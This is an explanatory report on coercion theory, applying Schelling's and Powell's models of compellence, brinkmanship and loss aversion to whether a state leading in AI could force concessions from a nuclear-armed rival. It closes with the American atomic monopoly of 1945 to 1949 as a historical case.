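# Compelling and deterring a nuclear-armed rival: what a lead in AI could and could not force

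## Two kinds of threat and a rival that can strike back

In international politics, coercion is the use of threats, or of limited harm with more to come, to change what another state chooses. It covers deterrence, which uses threats to keep a state from starting something, and compellence, which uses them to make a state do something, stop something or give something up. Scholars generally consider compellence harder, and it is harder still when the threatened state can retaliate with nuclear weapons. This matters for artificial intelligence because a country that pulled far ahead in AI might hope to dictate terms to its rivals, and some of its most important rivals would be nuclear powers.

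Most of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who separated coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or holds a thing directly, despite any resistance and regardless of what the opponent wants. Coercion leaves the opponent a choice and tries to make one option painful enough that he picks the other, so the outcome is up to the state being threatened. Biddle (2020) stresses this point in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, because officers tend to dislike the thought that their success depends on the enemy's cooperation.

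All four ideas have familiar examples. A parent who warns a child of the consequences of misbehaving is practising coercion. A sign outside a house advertising its burglar alarm is deterrence. Don Corleone practises compellence in *The Godfather* when he promises to make the head of a film studio an offer he can't refuse, because the man must now do something he would rather not do. Dragging a horse to water is brute force, but as Schelling noted, brute force cannot make the horse drink.

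Caesar's hostage-taking is a military example of coercion in general. As governor of Gaul, he kept several hundred hostages from tribes he distrusted so that he could threaten those tribes without mounting an expedition. The Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 includes examples of deterrence, compellence and brute force. American troops went to the Middle East in 1990 to deter Iraq from moving into Saudi Arabia. In January 1991, air strikes on Iraq served largely to compel it to leave Kuwait. The coalition also had an invasion force that could drive the Iraqi army out by brute force if Iraq refused to withdraw. A state that confronts a nuclear-armed rival seldom has that option.

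Even with such advantages, compellence has a poor record. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. That figure is for compellence in general, not for compellence of nuclear powers specifically. A comparable figure for deterrence is hard to find, because when a state does not attack, nobody can be sure that it ever meant to.

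### Why a demand is harder than a warning

A state that wants to deter can make its preparations and wait. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, compared this to putting a car across another driver's path, which leaves that driver to decide whether to hit it. If he tries to clear the road by threatening a collision, he has to get up so much speed that he can no longer stop and only the owner of the stationary car can prevent the crash. The side making the demand therefore has to move first. Words will often fail to convince anyone that it will carry out its threat, so it has to begin the punishment and continue until the other side complies, whereas a deterrent punishment comes only if the other side does what it was warned not to do.

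A state making a deterrent threat can wait forever, but a threat meant to force a rival to act needs a deadline. Without one, the target can keep putting off compliance. Schelling wrote, "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." The deadline also has to suit the demand. In his example, it is no use threatening to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. The coercer has to be ready to act when the deadline arrives, and the Soviet Union was not ready when its deadline over Berlin ran out.

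The two kinds of threat also differ in how clear their demands are. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far, and "cooperate" has almost no natural limit. Deterrent threats tend to need little explanation because the preparations themselves show what the other side must not do. It was obvious what the Western garrison in West Berlin was there to resist. Had that garrison pushed into East Berlin to make Soviet and East German forces give way, neither side could easily have said where the retreat should stop. Schelling saw the same problem in a hypothetical Western move to relieve Budapest in 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. The demand might have grown from Budapest to all of Hungary, with no clear limit after that.

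A coercer can try to fix this by spelling out the demand, but a precise demand is more humiliating to obey. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island off its coast in Chinese Nationalist hands, and it could go on saying that it would take the island eventually. A government that withdraws its troops by a stated date after a stated threat cannot hide that it gave in. The pressure itself adds to the humiliation. Schelling thought that American bombing of North Vietnam could strengthen Hanoi's wish to comply but also make complying harder, because any concession now looked like submission. For that reason, he saw some merit in demands that are private or a little vague. Downes, whom Biddle quotes on this, thinks that strong states habitually underrate how much a target cares about its reputation and so offer too little to make up for the damage. Coercers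 therefore have to weigh the clarity of a demand against the target's need to save face, and the theory offers no way to avoid that tradeoff.

The pressure must also be something the coercer can bear. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. With a compellent threat, the coercer usually has to start carrying it out and continue until the target gives in. Threatening a single, hugely destructive act works badly for this purpose, because the target won't believe the threat until the coercer acts, and by then the damage is done. A nuclear strike on a country that can return it is perhaps the clearest example. Schelling's way around the problem was to create a *risk* of disaster that both sides share, which makes the contest a test of nerve.

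Just as important, the pressure has to end when the target complies, or the target gains nothing by complying. Schelling's ideal compellent action would do little harm if the target gave way promptly and great harm if it did not. The coercer could not call it off, but it would stop automatically when the target complied. He admitted that international politics offers hardly any examples. A case from June 1945 comes fairly close. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left. Truman's demand was tied to a specific place, and the cut-off did Washington almost no harm, would plainly end when the French went home, and gave them no one to fight.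 The threat worked, but France was an ally that depended entirely on those supplies and had no comparable way of hurting the United States in return.

### Why the promise is harder to believe than the threat

A threat such as "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target also believes "and if you stop, I won't". This second half is called assurance, the promise, believed or not, that a state that complies will escape both the threatened harm and further demands. In deterrence, each month that the target stays back and is not attacked gives it more evidence that the promise is good. In compellence, the target has to give something up before it can find out whether the coercer will keep its word. "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" is credible only together with "and I won't then ask for a second mile", and a coercer without a long record of keeping its word can do little to show this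 in advance.

A little notation shows how much this matters. (The symbols are not Schelling's, though the reasoning follows his.) Let *c* be what compliance costs the target, loss of face included, and let *f* be what it expects to lose to later demands once it has given way. Let *h* be the threatened harm, *p* the chance that the harm comes if the target refuses, and *q* the chance that it comes anyway after the target complies. Refusing costs *p* × *h*. Complying costs *c* + *f* + *q* × *h*. The target does better by complying only if

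*c* + *f* < (*p* − *q*) × *h*

Governments that make threats tend to think about *p* and *h*. But if *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, only a tenth of the threatened harm gives the target a reason to comply, however terrible that harm may be. Great strength does not obviously help. It raises *p* and *h*, but it probably also raises *q* and *f*, since less prevents a very strong state from making new demands after the target complies.

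If a demand requires the target to behave well for years, or to stay out of a place for good, the coercer needs a guarantee that the target will keep complying. The obvious one is the ability to resume the pressure. Schelling mentions that after British air raids on Arab tribes between the wars, the British took hostages so that they could enforce the terms without more bombing. For the target, the drawback is that the same guarantee makes it easy for the coercer to demand more.

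### Telling a state to stop

Schelling placed a demand that a state stop what it is already doing closer to compellence than to deterrence, though it sounds like deterrence and governments like to describe it that way. The target has to change its behaviour, which raises the question of a deadline. The coercer may have to act first, because holding a threat in reserve has visibly not been enough. If the target does stop, everyone can see that it stopped.

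A demand that a rival stop an activity may be easier to specify when the activity is a distinct act, such as flights by American U-2 spy planes or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, because the demand can cover all of it. Support for insurgents is harder to define because it ranges from weapons and training to moral encouragement, and outsiders struggle to observe it or tell who is behind it. A demand to halt an AI project would probably be more like a demand to end support for insurgents. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI progress with the secret Soviet atomic test in Kazakhstan, which British and American weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive samples on paper filters. AI progress leaves no such trace in the air, and the article cites American shock at cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek as a sign of how badly one power can misjudge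 another's position.

The two kinds of threat are not always distinct. Once a war over territory is under way, the strategies for taking, holding and recovering it look much alike, and Schelling allowed that the distinction may then disappear. Deterrence can also turn into compellence. If a rival crosses a line despite a deterrent threat, the state that drew the line must now get the rival to go back, with all the difficulties of compellence. Some tactics, such as a blockade, give a compellent campaign some of the advantage of a deterrent one, because once the blockade is in place, the blockading state can wait while the other side decides whether to run it.

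### What a survivable arsenal adds

For most of history, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do its worst to the enemy's people. In both world wars, armies shielded the populations behind them, and the other side could do little that was decisive to those populations until the armies gave way. Schelling argued that nuclear weapons let a state devastate another without first defeating its army, and that the losing side can do this too, so victory "is no assurance against being terribly hurt". He also pointed out that opposing strengths may cancel each other, while opposing capacities to inflict pain do not. Adding tanks makes an enemy's tanks less useful, but adding warheads does not by itself make an enemy's warheads less deadly.

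This holds only if the weapons outlast an attack. Schelling observed that when two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, only the slower one will die. A nuclear state therefore needs a survivable arsenal, also called a second-strike capability, which means that enough of its nuclear forces would outlast a first strike to inflict unacceptable damage in return. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, published in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described how states build one. The United States spreads its warheads among missiles in silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. A small surviving force can be enough, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.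 An attacker that missed one submarine would probably suffer too much damage for the result to count as a victory.

The chance *p* that the coercer does what it threatens can stay high against a helpless target, whatever the demand. Against a survivable arsenal, carrying out a serious threat may bring nuclear retaliation, so the coercer will do it only for something worth that danger, and the target knows this. Meanwhile, *c* grows with the size of the demand. As the demand rises from a trade concession to a province to the survival of the regime, it reaches a ceiling above which compliance is no longer the target's better choice. Winter-Levy places this ceiling around a state's core interests, such as its territory and the survival of its government, and uses the United States and Russia as an example. The American economy is about fifteen times larger and American conventional forces are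 far superior, yet Moscow can always take steps that add to the risk of nuclear war when it cares enough about an issue, and this puts a real limit on American leverage.

There are two reasons to doubt that even a very large advantage would lift the ceiling. First, the weaker side can deter the stronger one without being able to win the exchange, or even to suffer less in it. Schelling wrote that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. The West did not think the Soviet Union was stronger or that war would hurt the Soviet bloc less. Second, the stronger side would lack full escalation dominance, a term Biddle takes from Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman for the ability to overwhelm the opponent in whatever area he chooses to raise the pressure. A richer state can have this in trade,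 at sea, in the air and in cyberspace, but not at the nuclear level against an arsenal it cannot destroy, and the opponent may choose to raise the pressure there. That arsenal also takes away the fallback that the coalition had in Kuwait, since invading to remove the rival's government would invite the retaliation the stronger side hoped to avoid.

Nuclear deterrence still leaves a stronger state plenty of room to coerce a rival. Winter-Levy says explicitly that it does not end pressure between states, or even the danger of outright war. How much the stronger state can force in a given dispute depends on how much each side cares about it, and the rival may well give up something minor.

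### The AI leader, and whether the arsenal survives

An AI leader is a state whose AI systems are well ahead of its rivals' and improve its economy, intelligence and weapons. A decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger position, in which a state's lead is large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep doing so. Loose talk about "winning" in AI often confuses the two. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale ties a decisive strategic advantage to the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By that standard, an AI leader whose rival keeps a survivable arsenal lacks a decisive strategic advantage, however rich and well informed the leader becomes.

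From here on, this report assumes that the rival's arsenal survives. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disputes this. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that escaped. A lagging state could build more weapons, but each one would cost it more than the leader would pay to defeat it.

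Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defending state will adapt, and that many of its countermeasures are cheap and crude, such as netting over roads, decoys, recordings of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker, and trucks that drive faster. They add that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, which would have to find and destroy every weapon at nearly the same moment on the first attempt. A president would have to risk the country on an AI system having correctly located every Chinese weapon.

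The reply seems stronger for now, partly because the cost cut Pimpale forecasts is much smaller than the one in his own example. To show how the balance could tip, he imagines an interceptor falling in price from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold cut, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. The tenfold cut he forecasts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, before counting any decoys the other side adds. His evidence on costs comes from two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing and components. He argues that components are overpriced for similar reasons, and he may be right. But even with cheap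 satellites, the attacker would still be unable to test the whole operation.

The assumption is weakest if AI progresses very suddenly, because countermeasures take time. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve too quickly for rivals to respond, could change the calculation. A rival could also react before that happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that if AI improves the tracking of nuclear forces, countries may come to doubt their ability to strike back and expand their arsenals. Pimpale expects them also to shorten the time they allow for decisions and to rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. An AI leader could therefore be making demands of a rival whose weapons are still safe from attack, but whose government no longer believes they are and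 keeps them closer to firing.

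## Stakes, loss aversion and the risk each side will run

Two states with survivable arsenals cannot convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that they can still coerce each other by raising the risk of one. A government that would never choose nuclear war can still take steps that make it more likely, such as putting its forces on alert or fighting a small war against the rival's troops. An accident, a false alarm or a panicking officer might then start a nuclear war. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it is easier to believe than a threat of deliberate attack because nobody has to decide to carry it out.

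His example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the threat would fail, because the hitchhiker would know the driver would never reach sixty. The driver needs speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain, and he has to run the same risk as the hitchhiker until the gun is gone.

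Strategists call this kind of contest brinkmanship. Each side raises the shared risk of war, or lets it rise, until one side backs down or war breaks out. A government can do this without being reckless. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, points out that it can dread every step and still take it because it dreads backing down more. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that such contests depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves".

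Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the risk up to the point where the lower bidder quits. A state that knows it will be outbid therefore does best not to bid at all. If both sides know which of them will run more risk, the less determined side gives way at the start or never makes the challenge, so there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more determined one.

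### Working out the limits

Resolve is the largest risk of disaster that a side will run before it gives way. Suppose that winning is worth *w* to a state, backing down costs it *s* and war costs it *d*. If it holds on at a risk *r* and the other side then yields, it can expect (1 − *r*) × *w* − *r* × *d*. If it backs down, it gets −*s*. Powell sets the two equal and finds that the state will hold on as long as the risk is below

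(*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

Suppose two states dispute something worth *v* to each of them. The holder has it, the challenger demands it, and a war would cost each of them *C*. The holder gains nothing new by winning and loses *v* by backing down, so it stands firm while the risk of war *p* is below *v*/*C*. The challenger gains *v* by winning and loses nothing by dropping its demand, so it presses the demand while *p* is below *v*/(*v* + *C*).

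With *v* = 10 and *C* = 1,000, the holder's limit is 1.00 percent and the challenger's is 0.99 percent. So far, possession alone gives the holder almost no advantage.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, changes this. Jervis (1992), in *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion*, took the idea from psychology and argued that states will run larger risks to keep something than to acquire it, which gives the defender of the status quo an advantage in resolve. Let *L* be the number of times more heavily a government weighs losses. The challenger compares a possible gain with a possible loss, so war counts for *L* × *C* and the challenger's limit falls to *v*/(*v* + *L* × *C*). The holder compares two losses, the thing it holds and the war. *L* multiplies both and drops out, so the holder's limit is still *v*/*C*. If *L* is 2, the challenger will run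 a risk of 0.50 percent, while the holder will still run 1.00 percent.

This puts anyone making a demand at a disadvantage. To make the holder give way, the challenger has to push the risk of war above 1.00 percent, but it would rather give up once the risk passes 0.50 percent.

The holder often has more at stake as well. If it values the thing at 50, perhaps because the thing is part of its own territory, it will run a risk of up to 5 percent, ten times the challenger's limit. A holder that values the thing at only 10 will run the same risk if it expects to lose another 40 to later demands once it has given way. A coercer that nobody trusts therefore faces a more stubborn rival, even over something minor. Like Winter-Levy, Powell thinks that a nuclear-armed regime whose survival is in question will nearly always have more resolve than the United States.

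The calculation counts the whole risk as one the challenger must run to win, but a rival that gives way quickly spares both sides part of it, which helps the challenger. Schelling allowed for this by letting *a* stand for the share of the risk that the side making the threat runs even if the target complies. That side can then threaten a risk 1/*a* times as large as it would otherwise accept. With *L* = 2 and *a* = 1/2, the challenger's limit is about 0.995 percent, just short of what it needs against a holder with equal stakes. With *a* = 1/4, the limit is about 2 percent, which would be enough against that holder but not against one prepared to risk 5 percent.

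The challenger gets this discount only if the rival believes the challenger will carry on after a refusal. A rival that has calculated the 0.50 percent itself has good reason to wait. For a deterrent threat, *a* may be close to zero, whereas the driver in the hitchhiker example has to speed up first.

### What a lead in AI would have to change

These formulas don't include the size of an economy or the quality of weapons. An AI lead helps in this contest only if it changes the stakes, the harm a war would do, or each side's control over the risk. With better intelligence, the leading side could also learn how much its rival will risk. That would let it avoid crises it was going to lose, but it would not make the leading side willing to risk more.

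The damage from war is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose AI-designed missile defences halve the damage the leader would suffer, from 1,000 to 500, while the rival's stays the same. With *L* = 2, the leader's limit rises from 0.50 to 0.99 percent.

| Case | Holder stands firm below | Challenger presses below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes, *L* = 1 | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| Equal stakes, *L* = 2 | 1.00% | 0.50% |
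| Holder's stake rises to 50, *L* = 2 | 5.00% | 0.50% |
| As above, and the challenger's war cost falls by half | 5.00% | 0.99% |
| As above, but the challenger's war cost falls by nine tenths | 5.00% | 4.76% |

Halving the damage the leading state would suffer in a war therefore only offsets its own loss aversion. If the rival has five times as much at stake, even a 90% cut leaves the leading state willing to run slightly less risk than the rival. A state that could avoid 90% of the damage would also be close to escaping the rival's deterrent, which would mean that the rival had little survivable arsenal left.

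Powell reached a similar result for the American missile defences that President George W. Bush ordered in December 2002. In his model, defences make the United States more willing to confront a small nuclear state and make that state more willing to back down, but both effects are small unless the defences are very good. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, expected the system to be 80 to 90 percent effective on the test range within a few years, but much less effective in real use.

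Powell also found that moderately good defences can raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. If a small state is clearly more determined than the United States, Washington doesn't push very hard and there is little danger. As its defences improve, Washington pushes harder, and it becomes less obvious who will give way first, so an attack becomes more likely. The defences have to be almost flawless before the risk falls below what it was without them. The risk can rise even if Washington doesn't overrate its defences. In the example above, a leader that halves what it would lose in a war against a rival with equal stakes ends up at 0.99 percent against 1.00, a near-tie in which both sides might expect to win.

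An AI lead could also change the stakes, though it is harder to say in which direction. A leading state with a booming economy might need whatever is in dispute less, but it might equally care more if the dispute were over the lead itself. The rival's stakes seem more likely to rise, because it would fear further demands.

An AI lead could perhaps help most with controlling risk, but making crises move faster would not be enough. Barry Nalebuff, whose work Powell cites, showed that in the basic model both sides quit sooner when the danger grows more quickly, so they run the same total risk. But the basic model leaves out conventional military strength. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds it by assuming that a challenger that brings more force puts more pressure on its rival but also makes escalation more likely. The challenger then brings less force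 when the defender is more likely to have greater resolve. On this account, a rival that obviously cares more can get a stronger state to hold back much of its force.

An AI leader might escape this tradeoff if it could win something useful by conventional means without much danger of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary only under certain conditions. One is that the challenger has an option that would work on the battlefield without causing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Better targeting and cheap autonomous weapons could plausibly create more such options. But in Schram's model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, conventional strength affects the length of a conflict as well as the balance of power, and with it the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. He finds that once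 a state takes this danger into account, it may need larger conventional forces to deter an attack.

The losing side in a conventional war can make it more dangerous for both sides. Schelling thought that the side losing a limited war had the most reason to raise the shared risk on purpose, because it had no better way of stopping the other side. According to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's work, he thought that the purpose of using nuclear weapons in such a war would be to confront the enemy with a higher level of risk, and that destroying the target would be incidental. A state that used its lead in AI to win every engagement could therefore push its rival to raise the risk sooner.

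### How heavily people weigh losses

The figure of 2 for *L* comes from experiments with small sums of money. In a typical one, a researcher offers people a coin toss on which they might lose $5 and asks how large the possible win must be for them to accept. On average, they ask for $10 or more. In another well-known experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to randomly chosen participants and found that the new owners wanted about $7 to sell them, while people without mugs would pay about $3.

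Estimates of *L* vary a good deal. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. *A Meta-analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2024) used a smaller set of experiments on gambles and found an average of only 1.31, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.53. In the example with equal stakes, the challenger's limit is 0.51 percent with the higher average and 0.76 percent with the lower one. The holder will therefore run about twice as much risk as the challenger in the first case and about a third more in the second.

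Some critics doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) argues that the mug experiments may show only inertia. It finds the evidence from bets somewhat better, but suggests that the effect appears mostly when the stakes are material and when refusing the bet does not preserve the status quo. A nuclear crisis easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to reconcile with Jervis's argument, because a challenger that declines to start a crisis does preserve the status quo. Inertia might still keep it from starting one, but once a crisis is under way, inertia gives the challenger no particular reason to quit before the holder does.

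Other findings suggest that the calculation understates the holder's resolve. People who turn down a fair gamble to win money will often accept one to avoid a certain loss. Quattrone and Tversky, in *Contrasting rational and psychological analyses of political choice*, applied this pattern to politics. Most people will gamble if the choice is between a certain loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. A holder choosing between giving something up for certain and running a small risk of war is in a similar position, and might stand firm at a risk somewhat above *v*/*C*.

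Politicians seem to share the general habit. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to ordinary citizens and to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to keep a policy when it was presented as the status quo, and to persist with a failing one after spending money on it. The wording of a choice also strongly affected the risks they would take. But no experiment could supply a value of *L* for a president deciding about war.

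Loss aversion matters less than stakes, even at the high end of the estimates. It roughly doubles the relative resolve of the side defending what it already has, while caring five times as much about the outcome multiplies that resolve by five. Someone who rejects all the laboratory evidence on loss aversion can still expect a state to risk more for its own territory than a distant power will risk to take it.

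### Who is defending what

The argument so far assumes that everyone agrees which side is the holder and which is the challenger. In practice, both sides may think they are defending something. Taliaferro (2004), in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, explains that great powers often take risks in regions that do not threaten their own security because their leaders fear losing relative power, status or prestige. They persist even as the costs mount. Such leaders think like holders even when their state looks like the challenger. In the calculation, their state is then also comparing two losses, so *L* drops out on its side too and its limit rises from 0.50 to 1.00 percent. A state that leads in AI could well see a rival's attempt to catch up as a loss of this kind, and would then see its demand that the rival stop as self-defence.

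A state can also become the holder by seizing what it wants. People in the mug experiment had only just received their mugs, yet they already wanted more than twice what others would pay for them. If governments adjust nearly as fast, a state that quickly seizes territory, as Pakistan did at Kargil in 1999, may soon see giving it up as a loss. The state that lost the territory is unlikely to have accepted the change by then, so both sides would be willing to run as much risk as a holder would. No one knows how long governments take to adjust.

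A more basic problem is that analysts often infer the stakes from the outcome. They might conclude that the Soviet Union cared more about Hungary in 1956 because the West stayed out, but if the West had gone in, the same reasoning would have shown that the West cared more. Because this reasoning fits any outcome, testing the argument requires measuring the stakes before the crisis, for example by what each side had already spent or which troops it had placed in harm's way. The recorded crises are also a biased sample, because a state that knows it would lose has a strong reason to avoid a crisis.

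A dispute's threat to a state's survival is not an especially good predictor of how much risk the state will run, though it is the obvious measure of the stakes. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the most dangerous nuclear crises involving the United States, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, concerned issues that were "far from existential". Washington ran serious risks in all of them. Reputation and alliances may explain why, but if analysts can add those to the stakes after the event, they can explain nearly any outcome. The claim that the side defending what it already holds has more resolve is safer as a guide to which side is more likely to stand firm than as an explanation of any single crisis.

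The risk itself is also in some doubt. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* observes that brinkmanship assumes war can easily start without anyone deciding on it. In many crises, though, someone still has to give the order to escalate. Leaders who trust themselves and their opponents to stop in time may put *p* close to zero, in which case neither side's limit matters much and a crisis can go on for a long time. But those leaders may be wrong. Schelling remarked that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't decide that the game is safe, and a government likewise learns very little about the risk of war by getting through one crisis without it.

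A government also cannot tell its rival what the risk is. As Schelling put it, nobody can announce that yesterday he was 2 percent ready for all-out war and today he is 7 percent ready. The government has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control, and then both sides have to guess how much the danger has grown. In theory, the difference between 0.50 and 1.00 percent decides who wins, but two governments in a real crisis could easily disagree by more than that about the risk they were already running.

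## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. If nuclear retaliation is what makes compellence so hard, compellence should have been easiest in the four years between, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. American officials wanted more representative governments in Eastern Europe, a Soviet Union without a bomb, Soviet troops out of Iran and, from 1948, an end to the blockade of Berlin. They got only the last two, and it is doubtful that the bomb had much to do with either.

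### A few bombs against 175 divisions

The United States had very few atomic weapons during its monopoly. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for every year, and more than double the official count for 1947 and 1948.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
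|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

By the official count, the whole stockpile of 1949 was smaller than the 200 warheads that one submarine can carry today. The official figures probably overstate the early arsenal, since in April 1947 there seem to have been parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Moscow had a fair idea of the numbers. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, attributes this to Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had worked at Los Alamos.

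*The Soviet Union versus the United States* (Avey, 2019) shows that getting the bombs to their targets was also difficult. Until mid-1948, the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. These were B-29s stationed in New Mexico, which could reach the Soviet Union only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could get only two ready per day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb. The B-36, which could fly over the Arctic from American bases, began entering service in June 1948, but there were few of them and their crews had little experience.

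The Soviet army could have taken most of Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within thirty days of mobilising. Some 30 to 35 of them were in Eastern Europe, outside Soviet borders. The British estimated in March 1949 that the Western powers could muster ten divisions and a few brigades against an attack. American intelligence rated a Soviet division at only half to two thirds of the combat power of an American one, but even by that measure the Soviet army was much stronger. NSC 20/4, the main statement of American policy, which Truman approved in November 1948, said Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months, though other estimates were two months.

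American war plans began with Allied troops withdrawing to Britain and the Suez area while bombers wore down Soviet industry with atomic weapons. Planners did not expect the bombing alone to defeat the Soviet Union, so a large army would still have to retake Europe. The Soviet Union could not hit American cities, but it could hurt the United States in a war by occupying the countries that Washington most wanted to protect.

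### Eastern Europe and the show of no fear

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to London in September 1945 for the first postwar meeting of the Allied foreign ministers. He and his British counterpart refused to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until both countries had broader governments than the pro-Soviet ones the Soviet army had installed. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, noted in his diary that Byrnes meant to have the implied threat of the bomb "in his pocket". Byrnes had no plan for using it beyond that. Holloway found that Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win Soviet concessions.

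Stalin directed the Soviet side by telegram. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov 1999) published key parts of his correspondence with Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. He reasoned that if the talks failed, the Western powers might sign a peace treaty with Italy on their own, which would give Moscow a precedent for signing its own treaties with Romania and Bulgaria. He therefore saw little to fear in a breakdown, and the British and Americans had not backed their demand with a penalty that hurt. According to the Department of Energy's history of these negotiations, Molotov asked Byrnes at one tense moment whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference ended with little done, and Byrnes went home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

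Molotov's joke was part of a policy. Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw extra toughness as the best way to devalue the new American "ace". Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In private, he called the bomb a powerful thing and told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. Andrei Gromyko, then a senior diplomat, recalled that the General Staff had their heads in their hands at the thought of ten or fifteen American bombs falling on Soviet cities. Soviet leaders hid this fear because they expected blackmail and thought showing fear would invite more. In the inequality for compliance, this means they thought *f*, what they would lose to later demands once they had given way, was large.

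Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concluded that the monopoly probably made Moscow more careful about using force but also "less cooperative and willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak". Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko similarly argue that Stalin's policy and Molotov's rhetoric at first hardened in response to Hiroshima, according to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. It is difficult to tell how much of this hardening the bomb caused. Stalin regarded control of Eastern Europe as vital, and his army was already there, so he might well have refused Byrnes anyway.

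The policy also had drawbacks for Stalin. Holloway thinks it ended the wartime alliance sooner than he had probably expected, and it helped persuade Western governments that they needed to rearm and form NATO.

### Asking Moscow to do without a bomb

In September 1945, Stimson proposed going directly to Moscow and suggesting that the United States would stop work on atomic weapons if the Soviet Union did the same. He wanted to reassure the Soviets, and he warned Truman that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen their distrust. The proposal met resistance at once. According to a State Department record from October, Byrnes told colleagues that he had begged Stimson not to recommend international talks on the bomb. Truman never fully adopted the idea, and the matter went to the United Nations instead.

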